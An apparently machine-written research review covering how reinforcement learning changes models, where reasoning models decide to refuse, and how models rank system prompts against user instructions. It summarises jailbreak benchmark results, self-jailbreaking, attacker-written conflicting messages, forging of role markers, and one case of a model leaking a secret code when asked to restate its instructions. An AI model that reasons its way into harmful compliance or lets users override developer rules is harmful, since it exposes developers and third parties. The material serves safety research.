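The conversion from scores to probabilities explains how a uniform change can have such an uneven effect. Raising one token's score by c changes its probability from p to

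p eᶜ / (1 − p + p eᶜ)

With c = 2, a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.65, while a probability of 0.0001 becomes only 0.0007. The internal change is the same size in both cases, but only the first is likely to alter the text.

Training can also change a model's internal states over the prompt. *Boosting Reasoning in Large Multimodal Models via Activation Replay* (2025) compared vision-language models before and after RLVR by reading token predictions from their internal states over the input. These predictions shifted more at low-entropy positions than at high-entropy ones, the reverse of the usual pattern in responses.

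Some internal states seem to change very little. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 stages of RLVR on school arithmetic. Simple classifiers trained to detect planted errors from the model's activations worked about equally well at every stage. Other classifiers could tell early from late versions of the model by its internal state at the final answer, but barely by its state at the reasoning steps. The study tested only one small model, whose accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%. The first version tested had already completed 200 training steps, so the study could have missed an early change.

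The token swaps also can't identify which earlier positions supplied the information behind the trained model's choices. They show that its choice of replacement token matters, but the model makes that choice after processing the entire prompt and solution so far with its own weights. Identifying those positions would require swapping cached states between the models, as Loos and Eberle did for narrow fine-tunes.

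All token positions share the same weights, so counting changed weights doesn't show which tokens changed. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning often changed only 5% to 20% of a model's weights. This sparsity may partly depend on numerical precision. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds that RLVR changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but it counts them in a 16-bit format that rounds away very small changes.

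Meng and colleagues measured the total size of the weight changes. Relative to the size of the weights, the change in Qwen2.5-32B was 0.0014 after reinforcement learning and 0.0035 after supervised fine-tuning. They take this as support for sparse, targeted updates, but a tiny change to every weight could give the same total as a large change to a few.

An update can also be simple without being sparse. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the largest rank-one part of each weight update captured the most important token-level changes. A rank-one update has the form

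ΔW = s u vᵀ

where s is a number and u and v are vectors. It usually changes every entry of the matrix. For an internal state x, it adds s(v · x)u to the output, so the effect is large where x points along v and small where the two are nearly perpendicular.

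## Where reasoning models decide to refuse

An ordinary chat model starts its answer straight after the assistant header, so its first few words usually settle whether it refuses. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace first. In the conversation about locks, the trace would start around position 27, and the answer might begin hundreds or thousands of tokens later. The outcome could be settled at the start of the trace, at some sentence within it, or at the markers that close it, and researchers have found evidence for all three.

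Much of this evidence comes from two small models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B). DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 800,000 samples from its much larger reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek trained R1 with a safety reward but documents no such training for the small models, which answer many harmful requests.

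### A drop at the first generated token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared these models, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen version, with ordinary chat models from the same families. They first found the attention heads that contributed most to refusals in the chat models. Switching those heads off changed the residual stream, and from that change they derived a refusal direction v_l for each layer l. The refusal score at token t is the average projection over all L layers:

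S(t) = (1/L) Σ h_l(t) · v_l

On harmful requests, the two kinds of model had fairly similar scores over the prompt. At the first generated token, the chat model's score stayed high while the reasoning model's dropped sharply. To measure this, let G(t) be the chat model's score minus the reasoning model's. Then

drop = [G(first generated token) − G(last prompt token)] / average size of the four scores

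If the chat model scores 2.0 at both tokens while the reasoning model falls from 1.8 to 0.2, the gap between them, G, rises from 0.2 to 1.8. Dividing that increase of 1.6 by the average size of the four scores, 1.5, gives a drop of 107%. Over 100 harmful requests, the average drop was 189% for R1-Llama-8B, 100% for the 14B model and 20% for R1-Qwen-7B.

Some of this gap may have little to do with safety. By that point, the chat model has usually written "I", as in "I'm sorry", and the reasoning model "Okay", so the two models are processing different text. R1-Llama-8B's score also drops on harmless requests. DeepSeek trained R1-Llama-8B from the pretrained Llama rather than the chat model, so the drop doesn't show that reasoning training removed a refusal signal the model once had.

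### Why the trace opens with "Okay"

Nearly all the replies that Yang and colleagues sampled from the two smaller models opened with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", including those that ended in a refusal. To see how this happens, they applied the output layer to the internal states at earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of the word each layer favours. In the last three layers, the likeliest words were:

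| Layer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | "okay" (0.31) | "Okay" (0.31) | "Alright" (0.11) |
| 31 | "Okay" (0.64) | "Alright" (0.21) | "okay" (0.09) |
| 32 | "Okay" (0.55) | "Alright" (0.45) | "I" (0.00) |

"Sorry" and "I" fell in the rankings as "Okay" and "Alright" rose, whether or not the model went on to refuse. The opening word therefore displaces the refusal phrase but does not determine whether the model refuses.

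Yang and colleagues also traced the preference for "Okay" over "Sorry" to individual words in the request. The strongest influence from an instruction word or formatting token, such as "Write" or a line break, was about 3.4 times the strongest influence from a harmful word. The ratio was about 2 in the chat models, but there they traced the opposite preference, for "Sorry" over "Okay".

### The same trained token in two places

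When Yang and colleagues forced the reasoning trace to start with the single word "Safety", harmful replies on the StrongREJECT benchmark fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in R1-Llama-8B and from 49.2% to 20.1% in R1-Qwen-7B. A full sentence about putting safety first worked less well. Adding the refusal direction only at the first generated token reduced the rates to 7.4% and 15.0%. These results show that the start of the trace is a good place to intervene, but not that the measured drop is what normally causes harmful answers, since a word like "Safety" stays in the context and can influence everything the model writes afterwards.

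The researchers then trained a new token for this purpose, called SafeToken. They froze the model and adjusted only the token's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers in R1-Llama-8B, on 1,000 safety examples. SafeToken goes at the very end of the prompt, just before the trace. For comparison, they trained another token in the same way but placed it at the front of the user's message, where it would act like a short system prompt. The table gives the share of harmful replies:

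| Model | Benchmark | No token | Token at the front | Token at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | StrongREJECT | 37.3% | 41.9% | 2.2% |
| R1-Llama-8B | AdvBench | 35.0% | 37.9% | 0.6% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | StrongREJECT | 49.2% | 64.9% | 4.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | AdvBench | 50.3% | 56.4% | 2.5% |

The token at the front was worse than no token at all, which is surprising because it was trained to make the model safer. The training may explain this more than the position does. Yang and colleagues used the same settings for both tokens, and settings that suit one position may not suit the other. Africa and Holmes did control behaviour with a token at the front, which served as the whole system prompt, but they had also fine-tuned the model's weights with that token in place.

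With SafeToken, R1-Qwen-7B's error rate on XSTest, which mainly tests for mistaken refusals, rose from 13.2% to 37.2%. On the jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak, R1-Llama-8B still gave harmful replies 23.2% of the time, down from 50.8%. Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often stop the model from recognising harm, which a token placed after the request can't fix.

### What the prompt has already settled

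If nearly every trace opens with the same word, any early sign of a refusal has to be in the model's internal states. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) trained a linear probe on the final-layer state at the first token of the trace to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The models tested were Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Given one request that the model refused and one that it answered, the probe ranked the refused one higher 84% to 95% of the time. A probe given only the word itself did little better than chance.

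Ri and colleagues also trained probes at points along the prompt. The probes predicted the outcome only weakly over most of the user's message and much better near the end of the prompt. This agrees with work on ordinary chat models, where refusal signals are also concentrated late in the prompt.

However, being able to predict the outcome at the first token doesn't mean it is already fixed. The state there depends only on the prompt and that token, so two traces for the same prompt that start with the same token have the same state at that point, even if one ends in a refusal and the other doesn't. The probe can detect how likely the model is to refuse a given request, but not whether a particular trace will end in a refusal.

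To test when traces become settled, Ri and colleagues cut them at several points and sampled eight final answers from each cut. They scored disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals among the eight. The score is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 when they kept only the first 20% of the trace. If just one answer differs from the other seven, the score is 0.44, so most sets of eight must have been unanimous.

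Text that looks like deliberation often has little effect on the final answer. In 15% to 34% of traces, the wording shifted at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of those shifts had no significant effect.

Other work suggests that the trace matters more. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), Chan, Yong and Bach used probes to predict the safety of answers from s1-7B models. The probes' F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 50 with none of the trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it. F1 can't be compared directly with Ri's ranking measure, but the steady rise suggests that in these models the trace adds information the prompt lacks.

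Intervening early in the reasoning trace can be enough to change the outcome. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason about images and text. When a safety classifier flagged a reasoning step, they inserted "Wait, think safely". Doing this only within the first one to three steps was usually enough to make the answer safe. They varied how many early steps were open to intervention, so the result doesn't show that a later intervention would fail.

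### Cutting the trace sentence by sentence

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) looked for the sentences that determine whether a model refuses. They sampled five traces for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, and five answers from each trace. Another language model scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. In R1-Llama-8B, the standard deviation of the scores for a request averaged 0.21 across all its traces and 0.11 within a single trace. In GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 0.045 and 0.003.

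These averages can exaggerate the influence of the trace when compliance is rare. If one answer out of 25 complies by chance, the standard deviation is 0.20 overall but averages 0.08 within traces. Individual requests give clearer evidence. For one request about identity theft, the five traces from R1-Llama-8B had average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with no variation within any of them.

For the next experiment, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept only requests whose scores had an overall standard deviation of at least 0.43 and an average standard deviation within traces of at most 0.03. If every score were either 0 or 1, the first condition would mean that the model complied between about 24% and 76% of the time. They drew 32 such requests at random for each of R1-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

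They then cut the traces before the first sentence and after each sentence. From each cut, the model wrote ten new completions, each with the rest of the reasoning and a final answer. Once the ten scores stop varying, the text before the cut has settled the outcome.

In R1-Llama-8B, the variation fell sharply over the first few sentences, and often after just one. To check this, the researchers supplied different opening sentences and sampled 15 completions from each. They also tried the same sentences on R1-Qwen-7B:

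| Request | What the opening sentence says | Score, R1-Llama-8B | Score, R1-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | someone is asking how to do this | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Identity theft | "I'm trying to figure out" how someone might do it | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Hoax website | the user is asking for one | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hoax website | "I need to create" one | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Insulting a classmate online | the user is asking for help with this | 0.00 | 0.00 |
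| Insulting a classmate online | "I need to come up with some comments" | 0.99 | 0.93 |

All six sentences start with "Okay, so". In these examples, the model refused when the opening described the request as coming from someone else, and mostly complied when the opening treated it as the model's own task. The pattern isn't exact, since an opening about needing to help "this person" write a fake political story scored 0.32 in R1-Llama-8B. The two models may share these associations because both learned from R1's traces.

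In GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, scores became consistent gradually over the trace, and no single sentence settled most cases. OpenAI trained it to reason about written safety rules before answering, while the R1 models learned by imitating finished traces, which might explain the difference. But GPT-OSS-20B is also larger, and Yamaguchi and colleagues can't separate the two explanations.

Later sentences in the reasoning trace can also supply a reason to comply. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that models trained to reason about harmless mathematics or code sometimes reasoned their way to answering harmful requests, for example by assuming that the user had good intentions. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports that refusal in R1-Llama-8B depends on the text of the trace as well as on the activations.

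### The refusal cliff

The third possible location is the end of the trace, where Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found a sudden drop in a refusal score. Their probe is a logistic regression on the final-layer state h:

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts any number into a probability, and w and b are learned. The training examples were harmful requests the model had refused and harmless requests it had answered. Yin and colleagues took each state from the last of the template tokens that close the trace. The probe classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly. They then applied it at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace.

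In poorly aligned models such as R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B, the score on harmful requests rose, levelled off, and then fell abruptly over the last few template tokens. Before the fall, it was about as high as in safer models from the same family. In Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, which do better on safety tests, the score showed little or no abrupt fall and sometimes rose at the end.

The closing template is the same in every trace, so any difference between traces there must come through attention. Yin and colleagues therefore ran each attention head's output at the cliff through the probe on its own. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed the score strongly towards compliance. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced harmful replies to below 10%. According to their equation, this switches off a head at every position, so the test shows that these heads affect refusals but not that they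 do so at the end of the trace.

Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an immediate answer made the cliff smaller and refusals more common. The reasoning itself therefore seems to make these models more likely to comply, either because of its content or because long reasoning dilutes attention to the request.

To repair the models, Yin and colleagues looked for training examples with the largest fall from the plateau to the final score. They fine-tuned the two R1 models on the top 700 of about 40,000 examples and compared the share of harmful replies with that from other selections:

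| Training examples | R1-Llama-8B, JailbreakBench | R1-Qwen-7B, JailbreakBench | R1-Llama-8B, WildJailbreak | R1-Qwen-7B, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| all 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,616 chosen by a safety classifier | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest cliffs | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Seven hundred selected examples recovered most of the benefit, but the table doesn't compare them with 700 chosen at random. Small safety datasets can work well without this kind of selection. In comparisons by Yang, Yu and colleagues, STAR-1, a method that uses 1,000 examples, reduced R1-Llama-8B's harmful replies on StrongREJECT from 37.3% to 0.3%.

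### Which findings conflict

The clearest conflict is between the first-token collapse and the refusal cliff. In the same two R1 models, the first measure of refusal falls as the reasoning trace begins, while the second stays high until the trace ends. The two measures can't both be right if they track the same refusal signal.

The two studies probably measure different things. The directions used by Yang, Yu and colleagues come from attention heads that favour opening with "I" over "Sure" in a chat model, so they should track readiness to begin a refusal. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, so it could be detecting harmful content as well as refusal. A trace about identity theft would then score high throughout, whether or not the model was going to refuse. The probe's score may predict the answer better at the closing template,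 where the researchers trained it. On this reading, much of the plateau is recognition of harm, which Zhao and colleagues found can be separated from refusal in chat models.

*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) supports this reading with a small experiment on medical requests, in which researchers translated a model's internal states into words. Safety concerns appeared while the model was reading 11 of the 14 requests it went on to refuse and none of the 20 harmless ones. They also appeared for six harmful requests that it answered. An explicit stance of refusal mostly formed only once the model started writing, and it never formed in those six cases. Settling the question for the R1 models would require running both refusal measures on the same traces.

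Findings on GPT-OSS-20B also seem to conflict. Ri and colleagues could predict its refusals from the first token, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues saw the outcome form gradually. Here the choice of requests explains most of the difference. Ri's set includes many requests that the model consistently refuses or consistently answers, and a probe does well by telling those apart. Yamaguchi's set excludes them and keeps requests where the prompt doesn't determine whether the model will refuse.

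Ri's measurements can be reconciled with the cliff. The separation between traces that end in refusal and traces that end in compliance was high at the first token, low in the middle and high again at the end, including in R1-Llama-8B. A cliff would produce that final rise if the score fell in the traces that comply and stayed high in those that refuse. Ri's measure divides the difference between the groups by the variation within them, and the text varies most in the middle of a trace, so the low middle doesn't mean that the outcome has become open again.

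The remaining findings describe successive stages. By the end of the prompt, the model is already likely to refuse some requests and answer others. When the prompt doesn't determine the outcome, the first sentence of the reasoning often does in R1-Llama-8B, while GPT-OSS-20B takes longer. The closing template then turns the result into an answer. The cliff therefore more likely reflects an earlier outcome showing up in the probe than a late reversal. But the last stage could still affect the outcome. If certain heads suppress refusal at the end of every trace of a certain kind, the outcome would depend on those heads even though it was predictable from the first sentence.

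### Before and after further training

Most of these experiments use a finished model, so they don't show which stage of training created each signal. Ri and colleagues provide some before-and-after evidence by retraining their four models with several safety methods. The outcome remained about as predictable from the first token after training on the model's own traces, but became less predictable after training on traces written elsewhere, with the ranking score falling by an average of 0.11. Neither kind of training consistently increased the number of shifts in the reasoning that changed the answer.

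Additional reasoning training didn't obviously move the decision to refuse into the reasoning trace either. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which Microsoft made by adding reinforcement learning to Phi-4-Reasoning, had the same pattern of high separation at both ends of the trace and low separation in the middle. Ri and colleagues don't establish whether the early signal comes from pretraining, instruction tuning or later training.

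## How models resolve conflicts between system prompt and user

When a chat model refuses a harmful request, the rule it applies usually comes from training. Developers also write rules into the system prompt, and users sometimes ask for things that break them. The model then has two conflicting instructions in the same token sequence, and which one it follows depends on how well it has learned to rank their sources.

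### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that attackers could override a developer's instructions partly because models gave the system prompt no more weight than text from users and third parties. They proposed a fixed order of priority and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on generated conversations to follow lower-ranked instructions when they were compatible with higher-ranked ones and ignore them when they conflicted.

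OpenAI now uses four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. The system message comes from OpenAI, the developer message from whoever builds the application, and tool messages from sources such as web searches. Most open models have no separate developer rank, so developers put their instructions in the system prompt.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking formally. Let B₀ be all possible responses and Cᵢ the responses that satisfy the i-th role, starting from the highest. Then

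Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

If the system prompt requires English and the user asks for fewer than fifty words, both instructions apply. If the user asks for French instead, no response can satisfy both instructions, so only the system prompt applies. If the user asks for French and fewer than fifty words in one message, applying the formula to the whole message would discard the word limit too, so a model should apply the formula to each instruction separately.

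Training a model to prioritize conflicting instructions correctly is hard. A model can break a rule because the task is too difficult rather than because it has the wrong priorities, and it can pass many tests by refusing anything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore used easy tasks that a short program can grade, such as including a certain word or writing valid JSON (a standard data format). During reinforcement learning, an attacker model wrote the conflicting message, tried it on the current version of the model and revised it. Some requests only looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as a failure.

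The starting model was GPT-5-Mini, a finished chat model:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 hierarchy benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |
| Human attackers who adapt to the model | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Harmless requests that look forbidden | 79% | 100% |
| Win rate against the older model o1 in ordinary chat | 71% | 66% |

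When the system prompt contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour also fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Conflicts between system and developer instructions did not improve, which is a little surprising, because learning a general rule about rank should have helped there too. The model may have learned mainly to distrust the user.

### How a model can tell who is speaking

In the conversation about locks, the word "lock" has the same embedding whether it appears in the system prompt or the user turn. The model has to infer the word's source from its position and from the template tokens at positions 12 to 14, and attention has to carry that information to the words that follow.

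*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that neither position nor role markers reliably show where text came from. Position encodes only where a token stands in the sequence, and the markers belong to the same vocabulary as all other text, so untrusted text can imitate them. Software can filter out the exact markers, but a deeper problem remains. By probing models' internal states, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify a text's role more by how it sounds than by its markers.

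One alternative is to mark the role on every token. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) describes and extends a method called instructional segment embedding, which adds a learned vector for the role to each token's embedding:

xᵢ = E(tokenᵢ) + R(roleᵢ)

*ASIDE* (2025) separates only instructions from data. An instruction token keeps its usual embedding, E(token), while a data token gets Q E(token), where Q is an orthogonal matrix such as a rotation. Further matrices could represent more ranks, such as system, user, data and output, so that the word "lock" would start from a different vector depending on who wrote it.

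The software assigns these marks, so users cannot forge them by typing. Later layers can still mix or overwrite the information, however, and the model still has to learn what to do with it. It is also not always possible to sort text into instructions and data in advance. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks when a product will come out. The question is data if the user wants a summary of new emails, but something to act on if the user wants the model to answer them. Marking the source instead avoids this difficulty, since the email comes from a tool in both cases.

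### Eight models, three patterns

Most models in use rely on template tokens, and some learn to treat them as a sign of authority much better than others. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chat models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as writing in bullet points or in paragraphs. Each pair was tested both ways, swapping which instruction was in the system prompt and which was in the user message, with 50 tasks and 25 combinations of wording for the two messages. A program checked which instruction each reply followed.

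All eight models followed a lone instruction at least 94% of the time, wherever it stood. In a conflict, they followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time. Part of this spread could come from a habit of following whichever instruction comes first or last. To remove that, the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message, in the same order, and subtracted:

system authority delta = rate of following the system prompt − rate of following the same instruction when it comes first in the user's message

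If a model obeys the system prompt in 60% of conflicts and the first of two user instructions in 40%, the delta is +0.20. The table also gives the share of replies that commented on the conflict:

| Model | System authority delta | Replies that mention the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 | 34.3% |
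| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | 5.9% |

Putting an instruction in the system prompt gives it more authority with the top three models, but makes almost no difference with Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 E2B. Gemma 3's template has no system role and puts the system text into the user's turn, which probably explains its result. Gemma 3 often detected the contradiction between the two instructions, then followed one of them more or less at random.

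Qwen2.5 and the two Llama models followed an instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it came first in the user's message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues call this anti-hierarchy behaviour, but it may not show that these models generally give less weight to system prompts. The task was always in the user's message, and a model may favour whichever instruction comes with the task.

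Within the Gemma 4 family, the delta grew with size, but the comparison covers only three models, and the larger ones may also have had better hierarchy training. Size alone clearly isn't enough, since Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the table, does nearly as badly as the 8B version.

The effect of wording also varied by model. Asserting the system prompt's authority in its text raised compliance by 27 points in gpt-oss-20b but barely raised it in Llama-3.1-8B. Adversarial wording in the user's message reduced compliance to 2% or less in the two Llama models but caused no such collapse in the top three models.

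### Reading the outcome before the reply

Llama-3.1-8B almost always sides with the user, so Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested whether they could predict the winner of a conflict from the model's internal states at the last prompt token. They trained linear probes on equal numbers of conflicts won by the system prompt and by the user, and the best probe was right 97% of the time. The best probes for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b were right 95% and 93% of the time, but they used internal states from the reply, at its last token for Qwen2.5-7B and its first for gpt-oss-20b. These two results therefore don't show that the outcome could be predicted before the reply began.

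Some of this is easy to predict without looking inside the model. For Llama, a classifier given only the conflict type, the wording styles and which instruction was in the system prompt was right 80% of the time. The researchers treat the remaining 17 points as evidence of an internal signal about the conflict.

That gap may overstate the probe's advantage. The comparison classifier added up its clues separately, so it couldn't learn a rule like "this model prefers bullet points whoever asks for them", which requires combining the type of conflict with its direction. Activations can easily carry such a preference. As Balp-Straffon and colleagues acknowledge, any model that sometimes follows the system prompt and sometimes the user must also encode the difference at the last prompt token, where it prepares its first word. The probe shows that the outcome is readable before the reply starts,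 but not that the model represents the system prompt as having a higher rank and overrules it.

### Why an average of directions steers better

Steering is a stronger test. The researchers chose four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the first word. For each conflict c they trained a separate probe at layer 12, with direction θ_c pointing towards obeying the system prompt. They averaged the four and rescaled the result to length one:

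θ̄ = (¼ Σ θ_c) / ‖¼ Σ θ_c‖

Adding αθ̄ to the residual stream as the model wrote raised compliance with the system prompt, counting only coherent replies, from 0.132 to 0.395 at α = 5 and 0.530 at α = 7. At α = 5, the individual directions gave compliance between 0.11 and 0.26.

Averaging might help by shrinking the part of each direction that is specific to one conflict. Suppose each θ_c is the sum of a part s that all conflicts share and a part u_c specific to one of them, such as preparing to write a JSON bracket. If the specific parts are unrelated, averaging four directions halves the length of the specific part and leaves s unchanged. With s of length 1 and each u_c of length 2, one direction alone has a cosine of 0.45 with s, while the average has 0.71. Balp-Straffon and colleagues didn't measure these parts, so this is only an illustration.

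Pooling the four conflicts and training a single probe on them worked worse. The conflicts whose activations moved furthest dominated the logistic regression, and the resulting direction had little effect on the others. One setting appeared to double compliance, to 0.276, but 98.3% of the replies were repetitive loops.

Another pooled direction separated the outcomes best of all and still raised compliance only to 0.156. It uses the formula

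θ = Σ⁻¹(μ_system − μ_user)

where the μ's are the average activations for the two outcomes and Σ (here a matrix, not a sum) describes how activations vary within each group. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ favours small but reliable differences. Say the averages differ by 2 along one axis and 0.2 along another, with variances of 4 and 0.01. The formula gives (0.5, 20), which points almost entirely along the second axis. That is a good place to read the outcome, but a push in that direction hardly moves the activation along the axis where the two outcomes differ most.

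The rise to 0.530 was uneven across conflicts. For lists and greetings, steering worked whichever instruction was in the system prompt. For JSON, compliance reached 0.85 when the system prompt required plain English but stayed near zero when it required JSON. The tense conflict was similarly one-sided. In those two conflicts, the direction may push the model towards a certain kind of text more than towards following the system prompt. Some replies were also wrongly counted as compliant. One steered reply avoided the past tense by switching to the future, and the checking program counted it as present tense.

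The researchers tested the direction on the same four conflicts they had used to build it, all of which were about form. It might not transfer to other conflicts, including ones about safety.

### Social cues and system prompts

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), an earlier study of the same Llama model, produced a much less useful steering vector. It compared conflicts between system prompt and user with conflicts inside a single user message, where one instruction had social backing. For example, one instruction might come from a chief executive and the other from an intern, or one from a majority of professionals and the other from a minority.

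Probes at the last prompt token predicted the outcome well from about layer 10 of 32, and somewhat earlier and more accurately for system prompts than for social cues. The probe directions for the three social cues resembled one another, while the direction for system prompts was nearly perpendicular to them. The model therefore doesn't seem to use the same mechanism to weigh a developer against a user as it does to weigh an executive against an intern.

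Zeng also estimated how much each instruction contributed, through attention, to the first word of the reply. The contribution of a token t, added up over all heads and layers, is

LA(t) = Σ w · (aₜ vₜ W_O)

where aₜ is the attention that t receives, vₜ its value, W_O the matrix that writes the result to the residual stream, and w the output vector for the chosen word. Adding up the contributions within each instruction gives its share of the total:

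| | System prompt against user | Majority against minority |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked instruction has at least as large a share | 6.5% | 71.0% |
| The two shares have opposite signs | 25.6% | 16.4% |
| Higher-ranked instruction wins, among cases with opposite signs | 10.9% | 71.7% |

Zeng interprets opposite signs as evidence that the model has detected a conflict. On that interpretation, the model detects more conflicts between system prompt and user but resolves them reliably only when it has a social cue. The last row suggests instead that the model has a settled preference for the user, which is not what developers want. If it follows the system prompt 10.9% of the time, it follows the user about 89% of the time, which is more consistent than the result for majorities.

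The measure can give the wrong winner when the total contribution is negative. If the system tokens contribute −3 and the user tokens +1, dividing by the total of −2 gives shares of 1.5 and −0.5, so the system prompt counts as the winner even though its contribution to the chosen word was negative. The first word may also provide little evidence about a conflict over, say, the number of sentences.

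Zeng built a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for conflicts between system prompt and user from the average for conflicts between majority and minority, hoping to give system prompts as much influence as a social cue. In the published test, one instruction asked for fewer than five words about China's capital and the other for more than thirty. The vector made replies shorter whichever role had asked for the short answer. Zeng concludes that it strengthens instruction-following regardless of role, but it could simply shorten replies. A random vector of the same magnitude also had a partly similar effect.

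The two steering experiments subtract different things. Zeng's vector contrasts two kinds of prompt, so it mostly captures how the prompts differ. Balp-Straffon and colleagues averaged directions that contrast two outcomes of the same kind of conflict, which is closer to what they wanted to change.

### A system instruction as a change of weights

Steering adds a vector to the model's internal states, and a system prompt changes those states too. *The Safety Operator* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2026) expresses the effect of a safety instruction as a change to the weights, which is also what training produces.

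Take the activation that enters a feedforward layer at the last token before the reply. Call it A_clean without the safety instruction and A_safe with it, and let δ = A_safe − A_clean. The smallest weight change that has the same effect on the layer's first matrix W is

ΔW = W δ A_cleanᵀ / ‖A_clean‖²

The new matrix is then W S, with the safety operator

S = I + δ A_cleanᵀ / ‖A_clean‖²

With A_clean = (2, 0) and A_safe = (3, 1), for instance, δ is (1, 1) and S has the rows (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 1). Multiplying S by (2, 0) gives (3, 1), as it should. The operator stretches space in one direction by a factor called the safety eigenvalue:

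λ = (A_safe · A_clean) / ‖A_clean‖²

which is 6/4 = 1.5 in the example. A value of 1 is supposed to mean that the instruction has little effect.

Unlike the change made by training, this ΔW depends on the request and the token, so no single edit to the weights could replace the system prompt. The formula is also an identity, so it holds for any text placed before a request, whether or not the model obeys that text. And λ can equal 1 even when the instruction has changed the activation, as it would if A_safe were (2, 1). Dherin and colleagues rely on the two activations staying closely aligned, which they observed in practice.

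They tested whether λ matters by optimizing the instruction so that λ rose on harmful requests and stayed near 1 on harmless ones:

loss = −(average of λ² on harmful requests) + ρ × (average of (1 − λ²)² on harmless requests)

Removing Gemma 3 1B's one-sentence safety instruction raised the rate of successful attacks from 13.8% to 26.5% and lowered mistaken refusals from 19.6% to 11.6%. With a small ρ, the optimized instructions cut successful attacks below 2% but raised mistaken refusals above 50%. With a very large ρ, the model behaved much as it did with the original instruction. The best version, at an intermediate ρ, reduced both rates by about four points.

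Changing λ therefore changes how strongly the instruction acts, at least in this small model and a 4-billion-parameter version. But optimizing the instruction also changes other things about the activations, so the experiment doesn't isolate λ as the cause.

### Where reasoning models go wrong

Reasoning models write out part of how they handle a conflict, so researchers can look for the step that fails. Kariyappa and Suh distinguish three kinds of failure. The model may overlook or misstate a relevant instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or rank them correctly but then write a reply that violates the ranking.

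They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 541 conflicts about the form of a reply and 1,860 about safety. They inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting request. Another model read the reasoning behind each failed reply and identified the first step that went wrong.

The step that failed varied with the model and the type of conflict. On conflicts about form, Qwen3.6 mostly ranked the instructions wrongly when they were close together and mostly overlooked the system prompt's instruction when they were far apart. Gemma 4's failures also shifted towards overlooking instructions as the distance grew, but it failed much less often. On conflicts about safety, Qwen3.6 mainly ranked the instructions wrongly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly reached the right conclusion but didn't act on it. In one example, the model noted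 in its reasoning that the reply must not contain a secret code, but then restated its instructions in another form, as the user had asked, and included the code.

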